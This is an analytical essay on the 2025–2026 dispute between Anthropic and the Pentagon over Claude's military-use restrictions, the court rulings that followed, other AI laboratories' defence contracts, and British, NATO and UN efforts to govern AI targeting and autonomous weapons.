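In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

The uses Anthropic refused did not include targeting support. The day before the Pentagon's deadline, Anthropic's chief executive explained the company's position in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He defined fully autonomous weapons as those that choose and attack targets with no person involved. He called partially autonomous weapons vital to defending democracy, and listed intelligence analysis and operational planning among Claude's existing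 military uses. A program that ranks buildings for an officer to approve falls outside his definition, even if the officer approves each one in ten seconds. The use of Claude in Maven during the Iran war was therefore compatible with the restrictions Anthropic was defending.

Amodei gave different reasons for the two refusals. He said fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but today's models were not reliable enough for them, and he offered to help the Pentagon improve reliability. On surveillance, he argued that the law had fallen behind. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. Anthropic was therefore asking the Pentagon to forgo surveillance that might be legal.

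Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, wrote in a memo that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that at a meeting in December 2025 the company's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other control over operations. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive, in a remark to a software vendor, had questioned Claude's use in one operation. Neither side disputes that, before the government acted against the company, Amodei told the Pentagon he did not object to that use.

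### The ban and two opposite rulings

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept military use of Claude without the company's restrictions. He threatened to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk if it refused, or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude on those terms. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed out that one threat treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

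When Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal letter that followed was narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) read it as covering only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, and promised to keep supplying the military during the changeover.

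The Pentagon had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company on nearly every claim. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising official policy and had given it no hearing beforehand. The law in her case concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a top secret facility clearance while the restrictions were in place. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a contract, saying "I think we are very close here." Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose any AI vendor.

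The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, upholding the designation by two votes to one under a 2018 law on supply chain security (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a security risk. The majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. They also found that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, rather than over the company's support for regulating AI.

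Judge Lin relied on evidence that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model after delivery, while the appeals court emphasised what the company trains into the model beforehand. Both descriptions of the technology are accurate. But the government had conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model, so the majority's reasoning could extend to any laboratory that rejects the Pentagon's terms and whose models sometimes refuse requests.

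The designation under the 2018 law remained in force in November, and it bars the military and its contractors from using Claude. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Winning might not restore Anthropic's military business, because the Pentagon was about to finish moving its classified work to other models by October, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

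### What the other laboratories accepted

Google once set stricter limits than Anthropic. After thousands of employees protested against Project Maven in 2018, it let its contract lapse and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. It dropped both exclusions in February 2025, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security.

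In April 2026 Google agreed to supply its models for classified work. In a statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026), the company said it was "proud" to support national security but did not give the terms. The terms come from press reports, including MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google Joins OpenAI, xAI for a Classified AI Deal with Pentagon*. OpenAI published extracts from its contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The main public evidence for xAI's deal is a defence official's confirmation in Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026).

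| Company | Permitted use | Limit on weapons | Who controls the safety settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control | OpenAI, by its own account |
| Google (as reported) | Any lawful government purpose | No autonomous weapons, "including target selection", without appropriate human oversight | Google, but it must adjust them at the government's request |
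| xAI (per official) | All lawful use | None made public | Not public |

OpenAI says its contract protects the same two red lines as Anthropic's and adds a third against high-stakes automated decisions. The contract's weapons clause applies only where some other rule already requires human control. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not require manual control, so the clause may forbid little that the Pentagon would otherwise do. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes cannot loosen it. This could matter because Trump told Hegseth in June to update the directive. But in the published extract, only the directive has a date, and that date appears only in a sentence about testing.

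The company also relies on keeping its models in the cloud, since it says a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. This argument is persuasive for a drone that has lost its radio link, but much less so for a weapon that stays connected to a data centre. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, told The Intercept (2026) in March that he was "not confident in the language at all". Carson co-founded a political group partly funded by Anthropic.

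The reported Google clause at least mentions target selection, but it depends on the word "appropriate", and the company has no right to veto lawful operations. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called this "aspirational language with no legal restrictions" in a post quoted in Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

None of these terms would prohibit software from recommending a target that a person then approves. An officer could have used any of the four companies' models to help prepare the strike on the school in Minab without breaking the known limits.

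### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft's dispute with Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, began over the storage of data on the company's Azure cloud. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that the unit had been keeping recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls there since 2022. Leaked files showed 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data on servers in the Netherlands, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. Sources in the unit said officers planning an air strike in a crowded area would look through calls made by people nearby. The Israeli army denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data.

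After an earlier investigation, Microsoft said in May 2025 that it had found no evidence that the army had used Azure or its AI tools to harm people in Gaza. But it also said it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers and devices. The finding was therefore weak reassurance, because much of the relevant use might have taken place on those systems.

After the August report, Microsoft hired outside lawyers for a second review. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that they had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including the storage in the Netherlands and the use of AI services. Microsoft disabled some storage and AI services for the unit, citing its ban on mass surveillance of civilians. The reviewers worked from Microsoft's business records, such as accounts and internal messages, and did not open the customer's files. Smith acknowledged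 that the journalists' sources had information the company could not access.

The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first story and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud. An Israeli official said losing Microsoft's services would not harm operations. Microsoft continued to provide cybersecurity to Israel.

### Should suppliers have a veto?

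Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The democratic argument behind his objection is strong, because voters can remove a president but have no say over a company's chief executive. Katsas and his colleague similarly wrote that the president and the secretary must decide how to balance the risks. Some critics of military AI share the worry. In The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected to companies making decisions in war that are "ultimately state obligations".

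Relying on a supplier that sets such limits also carries military risk. In September 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend his Starlink satellite service to Crimea for a drone attack on Russian ships. He said that agreeing would have made his company complicit in a major act of war. Ukraine's commanders therefore had to plan around his view of escalation. Musk's xAI has since accepted the Pentagon's "all lawful use" terms.

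Anthropic answers that it never wanted a say over particular operations. It accepts that the military makes military decisions, and says that its restrictions cover broad kinds of use and reflect what it knows about how its models fail. Aircraft makers similarly set limits on speed and load, which air forces do not usually regard as vetoes. The comparison works fairly well for autonomous weapons, where reliability is the main issue and the manufacturer has useful evidence, but less well for surveillance, where the objection is mainly political and Anthropic has no special expertise. The Pentagon tests each new Claude model before approving it, so Anthropic is not the only one that knows the models' weaknesses.

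Congress has passed few rules on military AI, so allowing "any lawful use" leaves many of the limits to policies that the Pentagon writes and can change. A company that refuses to sell on those terms does not overrule voters, because the government can buy from someone else, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch suppliers.

A limit that both sides agree on before the sale is easier to defend than one that requires a phone call during a battle. If Michael's account of the December meeting is accurate, the offer of real-time exceptions was the weakest part of Anthropic's position. Anthropic presumably meant the offer to make its restrictions more flexible, but it would have involved the company's staff in urgent military decisions. Hegseth's response was also hard to justify as protection against a veto, because ending the contract alone would have removed any veto without forbidding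 contractors to buy Claude for unrelated work.

### What a supplier can enforce

Anthropic had much less power over the Pentagon than either side's rhetoric implied. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the company's restrictions on military use were purely contractual. The government version of Claude recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic could see neither the prompts nor the scores. If a unit had used Claude to run an autonomous weapon, the company would probably have learned of it from a leak, as Microsoft did. It could then have sued or withheld the next model. Withholding a model would have taken time to have an effect, but it would have mattered because models become outdated quickly.

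OpenAI describes stronger controls. It says it runs its own filters in the cloud, can update them, and has engineers and safety researchers with security clearances working alongside the government. This should let it notice some violations and cut off access, but it would still see mainly what users typed and what the model answered. If an officer asked for a summary of intelligence on a building and then approved a strike without reading the summary, nothing in the log would look wrong. Staff with clearances also cannot freely tell the public what they find.

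Training is the only control that stays with a model on a classified network. It is imprecise, because a model usually cannot distinguish coordinates for an exercise from those for an air defence plan or an unlawful attack. Armed forces have good reason to dislike refusals when missiles are incoming. A document that the Pentagon released to The Intercept called for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says it rejected that wording in a draft and never agreed to it. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation. The Pentagon says the phrase is in no active contract with OpenAI, but has not released the final text. The Intercept is separately suing OpenAI over copyright.

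Competition limits all of these controls. Palantir took over much of Maven after Google left. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies. *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), from Senator Warren's office, lists them as SpaceX (now the owner of xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Warren complained that the Pentagon had released no meaningful information about the limits in their contracts.

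A supplier has the most leverage while its customer is still moving to a replacement. Unit 8200 apparently took days to move, at least for the stored calls. The Pentagon needed more than six months to remove Claude and used it in a war in the meantime. Replacement would be harder if all the large laboratories insisted on the same terms, and OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer its terms to every laboratory. The terms would do more to improve oversight of targeting if they required the military to record how often reviewers reject a model's suggestions and to share the error rates with the supplier. None of the contract language the companies have published requires this.

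## Rules in Britain, NATO and the United Nations

Britain wants targeting software mainly to deter Russia, and to strike faster if Russia attacks a NATO country. Unlike South Korea, it has no public plan to destroy an enemy's missiles before launch. In its Strategic Defence Review of June 2025, the government promised more than £1 billion for a "digital targeting web", which it wanted working by 2027. When a ship or satellite spotted a target, the network would pass the target to whichever aircraft, drone or gun was best placed to hit it.

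This restraint is only a matter of policy, because a network that can find a missile launcher after it fires can also find it an hour before. Britain's attorney general accepted a fairly broad view of what counts as an imminent attack in 2017, so a later government could use the same network for a pre-emptive strike and defend the strike with an existing legal argument.

Much of the Digital Targeting Web is still a plan. In November 2026 RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web* called it a strong concept that could speed up strikes and help Britain fight alongside its NATO allies. The paper argues that success depends on organisations, technology, trust and keeping the focus on operations.

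The army's part of the work is Asgard, a network that connects drones and other sensors to weapons through software that helps find targets. The army tried it in Estonia in May 2025, about four months after placing the first contracts. Officials said it cut the time between finding and striking a target from hours to minutes. *ARX robot first to plug into British Army’s ASGARD network* (West, 2026) reports that a ground robot fed targets into Asgard in Kenya in November 2026. The robot's maker, ARX Robotics, says this made the process ten times as fast.

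A tenfold gain in speed is hard to achieve without shortening the human check. Suppose the old process took an hour, including ten minutes for an officer to examine the target. The new process would take six minutes. Even if every other step took no time, the officer would lose four of the ten minutes. ARX may have timed only the steps before an officer sees the target, in which case the figure is little guide to how fast the army could responsibly strike.

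### What the Ministry of Defence requires

The Ministry of Defence said in 2022 that it opposed weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". It did not promise that a person would approve each shot. Its example was a ship whose defences might have to fire at incoming hypersonic missiles faster than a human could react. The ministry's wording is about as flexible as the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the ministry decides what each context requires.

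The more detailed rules are in JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI that the ministry published in November 2024. Unlike the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, it covers AI throughout defence, including software that only gives advice. Each major part of the ministry must appoint a senior officer responsible for its AI. Project teams must assess the ethical risks from the start and again as the system changes. The greater the risk, the more senior the person who must accept it, and the most serious cases can go to ministers.

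Those are good rules for Asgard, since someone has to sign off on the risk before the army uses the software. But JSP 936 sets no maximum error rate for a program that proposes targets and no minimum time for reviewing each target. It is also internal policy, so the ministry writes it, applies it, judges whether its own staff have complied and can change it without asking Parliament.

Parliament has examined the subject mostly through committees. In *Proceed with Caution* (December 2023), a House of Lords committee reported that the government's promises on AI in weapons had not matched reality. It wanted an agreed definition of autonomous weapons and better information for Parliament. The government declined to adopt a definition. The Commons Defence Committee's January 2025 report on military AI concentrated on skills and industry. Neither committee can require the government to show it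 classified test results.

The ministers who answer to Parliament have also changed quickly. Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026) reports that John Healey resigned as defence secretary during the summer and Wes Streeting soon replaced Healey's successor, Dan Jarvis. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) says the new government has since stepped up its ambitions for military AI. *Britain's military AI revolution* (Overton, 2026) raises concerns about secrecy, weak safeguards and reliance on private contractors.

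### Counting civilian deaths

*Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026) criticises the Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm. The best-known example is the air campaign against Islamic State. The ministry estimated that British strikes in Iraq and Syria killed or injured about 4,300 fighters between 2014 and early 2021, and acknowledged one civilian death. In 2023 the Guardian and Airwars identified six strikes in Mosul, probably British, that killed 26 civilians.

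The ministry replies that it investigates credible reports and takes great care to avoid civilian harm. But it has usually wanted firm proof before it accepts that a civilian died, and such proof is hard to get from the air because a pilot can rarely see who was inside a building. Without that proof, the record shows no civilian harm.

If the official count before Asgard is close to zero, a count close to zero afterwards will look like success even if the software is bad. Engineers would also have few recorded mistakes to learn from. JSP 936 requires project teams to manage the risk of harm, which is difficult without measuring it. The ministry could fix this before the targeting web is finished by sending investigators to a sample of strike sites, where that is possible, and by accepting evidence from hospitals and relatives.

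### NATO's version of Maven

NATO bought its own version of the Maven Smart System in March 2025, after a procurement of only six months. Allied Command Operations, which plans and runs the alliance's operations, uses the system to combine intelligence and support targeting. NATO did not publish the price.

NATO members agreed on six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021. Under these principles, AI should be lawful, reliable, traceable and as free of unwanted bias as possible, with a human accountable for it and a way to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. The principles apply to software that recommends targets as well as to weapons. NATO also set up a review board to turn them into practical standards, but the board is advisory and cannot punish member states.

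A shared system makes it harder to say who answers for a mistake. Suppose one ally's old database entry describes a school as a barracks. NATO's software ranks the building as a target, a multinational staff proposes it, a commander from a second country approves it, and a pilot from a third bombs it. Governments usually keep the right to veto targets for their own aircraft, so the third country cannot blame NATO for the order. But its pilot may know nothing about the entry's history. The first country can say that it only shared intelligence. NATO is not a party to the Geneva Conventions, and victims would find it very hard to sue NATO.

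After the 2011 air war in Libya, which NATO fought without Maven, the alliance would not tell relatives of the dead which country had carried out the strikes. Denmark acknowledged only in January 2024, more than twelve years later, that its aircraft had probably taken part in two attacks that killed 14 civilians.

Software could shorten such an inquiry by recording which ally supplied an entry, when somebody last checked it and who approved the strike. The obstacle is political, because NATO would have to agree before a war which government investigates and that every ally whose data contributed to the strike must open its records. Its published principles call for traceability but require neither of these commitments.

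### Why UN talks leave out decision support

The main UN talks on military autonomy take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons there since 2017. Its mandate covers systems that attack without further human intervention, so it excludes a program that produces a list of targets for an officer.

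Blanchard and Bruun trace the historical reasons for this in their comparison of the two kinds of system. The talks grew out of worries about drones and robots killing people without human oversight. Diplomats also chose to define the problem by what a weapon does, regardless of the technology it contains. Concern about decision support came later, largely from reports about Gaza and Ukraine, and is partly about AI and mass data collection. In June 2025 no international forum was devoted to decision support.

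The omission could encourage governments to relabel weapons. If a treaty banned weapons that select their own human targets, a government could add an approval button to one and call the result decision support, however little the approving officer checked.

Blanchard and Bruun set out three ways to respond. First, states could bring decision support into the existing talks, which already have a decade of expertise on human control, but the category is broad enough to include software for ordering spare parts. Second, they could start a separate process, which could also consider surveillance and privacy but would take years to set up and might produce rules that conflict with those on weapons. Third, they could rely on general principles for military AI, which would be easier but would probably yield few detailed safeguards for targeting. Blanchard and Bruun recommend that states seriously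 consider the separate process.

A separate group limited to software that proposes people or places for attack would avoid most of the problem of breadth. It could also build on the experts' draft report of July 2026, which, according to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), required realistic testing and predictable, traceable and explainable systems. Most of those requirements would apply whether a machine or a person releases the weapon.

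### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

That draft also contained prohibitions, including one on autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) urged states to treat the draft as the basis for a treaty. In September the experts adopted a much weaker report, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026).

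The decision then passed to the CCW's review conference in November, which works by consensus, so any of its 128 member states can block a text. Russia held up the agenda on the first day. A clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but the text was cut back during the week. Løvold, who writes for an organisation that wants a treaty, reports that at about two in the morning on the last night the text still contained the word "negotiate" and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, both had been removed because Russia objected.

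States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that they will decide afterwards whether it will be legally binding. The Swiss ambassador who presided called this a significant step forward. It is a small advance, since the group's previous task was to formulate elements of an instrument and it is now supposed to produce the instrument itself. But Russia and the United States can each still veto the result, and the new task does not cover decision support.

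Midway through the conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots reported that 98 states supported a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons. Jurist describes the same 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one, so the number of firm supporters may be lower.

### The voluntary declarations

Outside the CCW, governments have agreed on broader, non-binding texts about military AI, which also cover targeting software. The Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in 2023.

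| Text | Who supports it | What it asks about targeting or warning | Who can check compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly resolution on military AI, December 2024 | 159 states in favour, Russia and North Korea against | Respect for international law and a human-centred approach, with no detail on targeting | Nobody |
| General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command, December 2025 | More than 110 states in favour, the United States and Russia against | Human control of nuclear command systems | Nobody |
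| US-led Political Declaration, 2023 | More than 50 states, including Israel, South Korea and Britain, but not China or Russia | Legal reviews, senior oversight of high-risk uses, training against automation bias | Nobody, though members meet to compare practice |
| REAIM Blueprint, Seoul, 2024 | About 60 states, including the United States but not China | Human involvement in the use of force and in actions that inform a nuclear decision | Nobody |
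| REAIM document, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 states present, without the United States or China | Human responsibility, clear chains of command, testing | Nobody, though states may share information on their oversight |

Of these texts, the Political Declaration is the most useful for decision support, which it expressly covers. It also shows most clearly how little a voluntary text can settle. The United States and Israel both endorsed it, but outsiders still cannot find out whether the officers who used Maven or Lavender had the training it calls for.

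The first version of the US Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, from February 2023, called for human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. This was its most important sentence on early warning, but the United States removed it from the final version that November, before most states had joined. The Seoul summit restored similar language the following year. China did not endorse the Seoul text, and its 2024 statement with the United States covers only the decision itself.

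Support for REAIM has fallen as AI has become more useful in war. China had joined the first summit's call to action and the United States had endorsed both earlier texts, but neither signed in A Coruña. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want responsible limits but fear that their rivals will not observe them. The Dutch government also launched a separate commission, GC REAIM, at the first summit. Its *Responsible by Design* (2025) gives detailed advice but does not commit the governments that attended.

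The General Assembly has mostly gathered states' views on military AI. Its 2024 resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect them, and the United Nations report *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025) summarises them. A follow-up resolution arranged informal talks in Geneva in 2026. The process is slow, but it brings Russia and China into a discussion about military AI as a whole.

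### What the Red Cross wants

The ICRC treats autonomous weapons and decision support differently. It wants a treaty on autonomous weapons and has asked for two provisions that the July draft lacked. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The other would allow other autonomous weapons to attack only things that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The ICRC illustrates the second provision with a civilian bus that briefly carries soldiers, which may be carrying ordinary passengers again by the time a weapon strikes.

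The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* of April 2025 makes 16 preliminary recommendations for decision support. Several address known failures. It says screens should let users challenge a recommendation and see how current the underlying data is, which might have exposed the outdated entry for the school in Minab. It also says users should check an output against all other reasonably available information and never treat it as the only basis for a legal judgement. Some units in Gaza reportedly used Lavender's output as their only basis.

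The ICRC also asks armed forces to preserve "tactical patience" by slowing down at certain points. This conflicts directly with what the software's buyers want. After an attack, forces should review how the software performed and how people responded to it, and suspend its use if they find a serious problem.

The ICRC recommends that decision-support tools never be part of nuclear command and control, a stricter limit than any nuclear power has accepted. Read broadly, this would forbid even a program that only helped warning crews recognise a false alarm.

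### New rules or existing law?

The United States prefers voluntary norms to a treaty, and Russia argues that humanitarian law already governs these weapons. British governments have also long held that the law is sufficient. All three argue that the duties to verify a target and to avoid excessive civilian harm apply whatever tools an army uses. A ban written around today's technology might soon be obsolete, or might outlaw a system that would have spared civilians. Countries that signed would also have to trust rivals whose software they cannot inspect.

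The other side includes the ICRC and a bloc of seven states whose leaders include Austria, Brazil and Mexico. They reply that diplomats wrote the existing rules for human decisions and did not specify how much of a judgement a person may leave to a machine. ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* reported that the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president said in August that the risks had intensified. Three days after the conference, the ICRC (2026) published a statement in which its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, told the Security Council that no technology should put the conduct of war beyond human control.

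The case for new rules is strong for autonomous weapons, because commanders cannot apply existing rules to an attack whose target they do not know. For decision support, defenders of existing law are right that it already contains the central duty, to verify targets. The law already required American forces to verify the building in Minab, and a second treaty repeating this would have changed nothing. But existing law does not require militaries to keep records of what the software recommended or to show them to someone outside the chain of command.

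Such a duty would also be easier to check than a limit on the software. Inspectors can count missiles, but an army could show them one model and install another later the same day. After a strike, investigators can ask for the logs, compare them with satellite images and witnesses' accounts, and note whether a government refuses to hand them over. States would resist because logs can reveal intelligence sources, so a treaty might have to let a small group of cleared investigators read them in private.

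Løvold concludes that states serious about new rules must now look beyond the CCW. Governments that could not get consensus there have done so before, negotiating treaties that banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 without the United States, Russia or China. The mine ban greatly reduced mine use and trade, even among some countries that did not join. But in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because they wanted mines available against a Russian attack.
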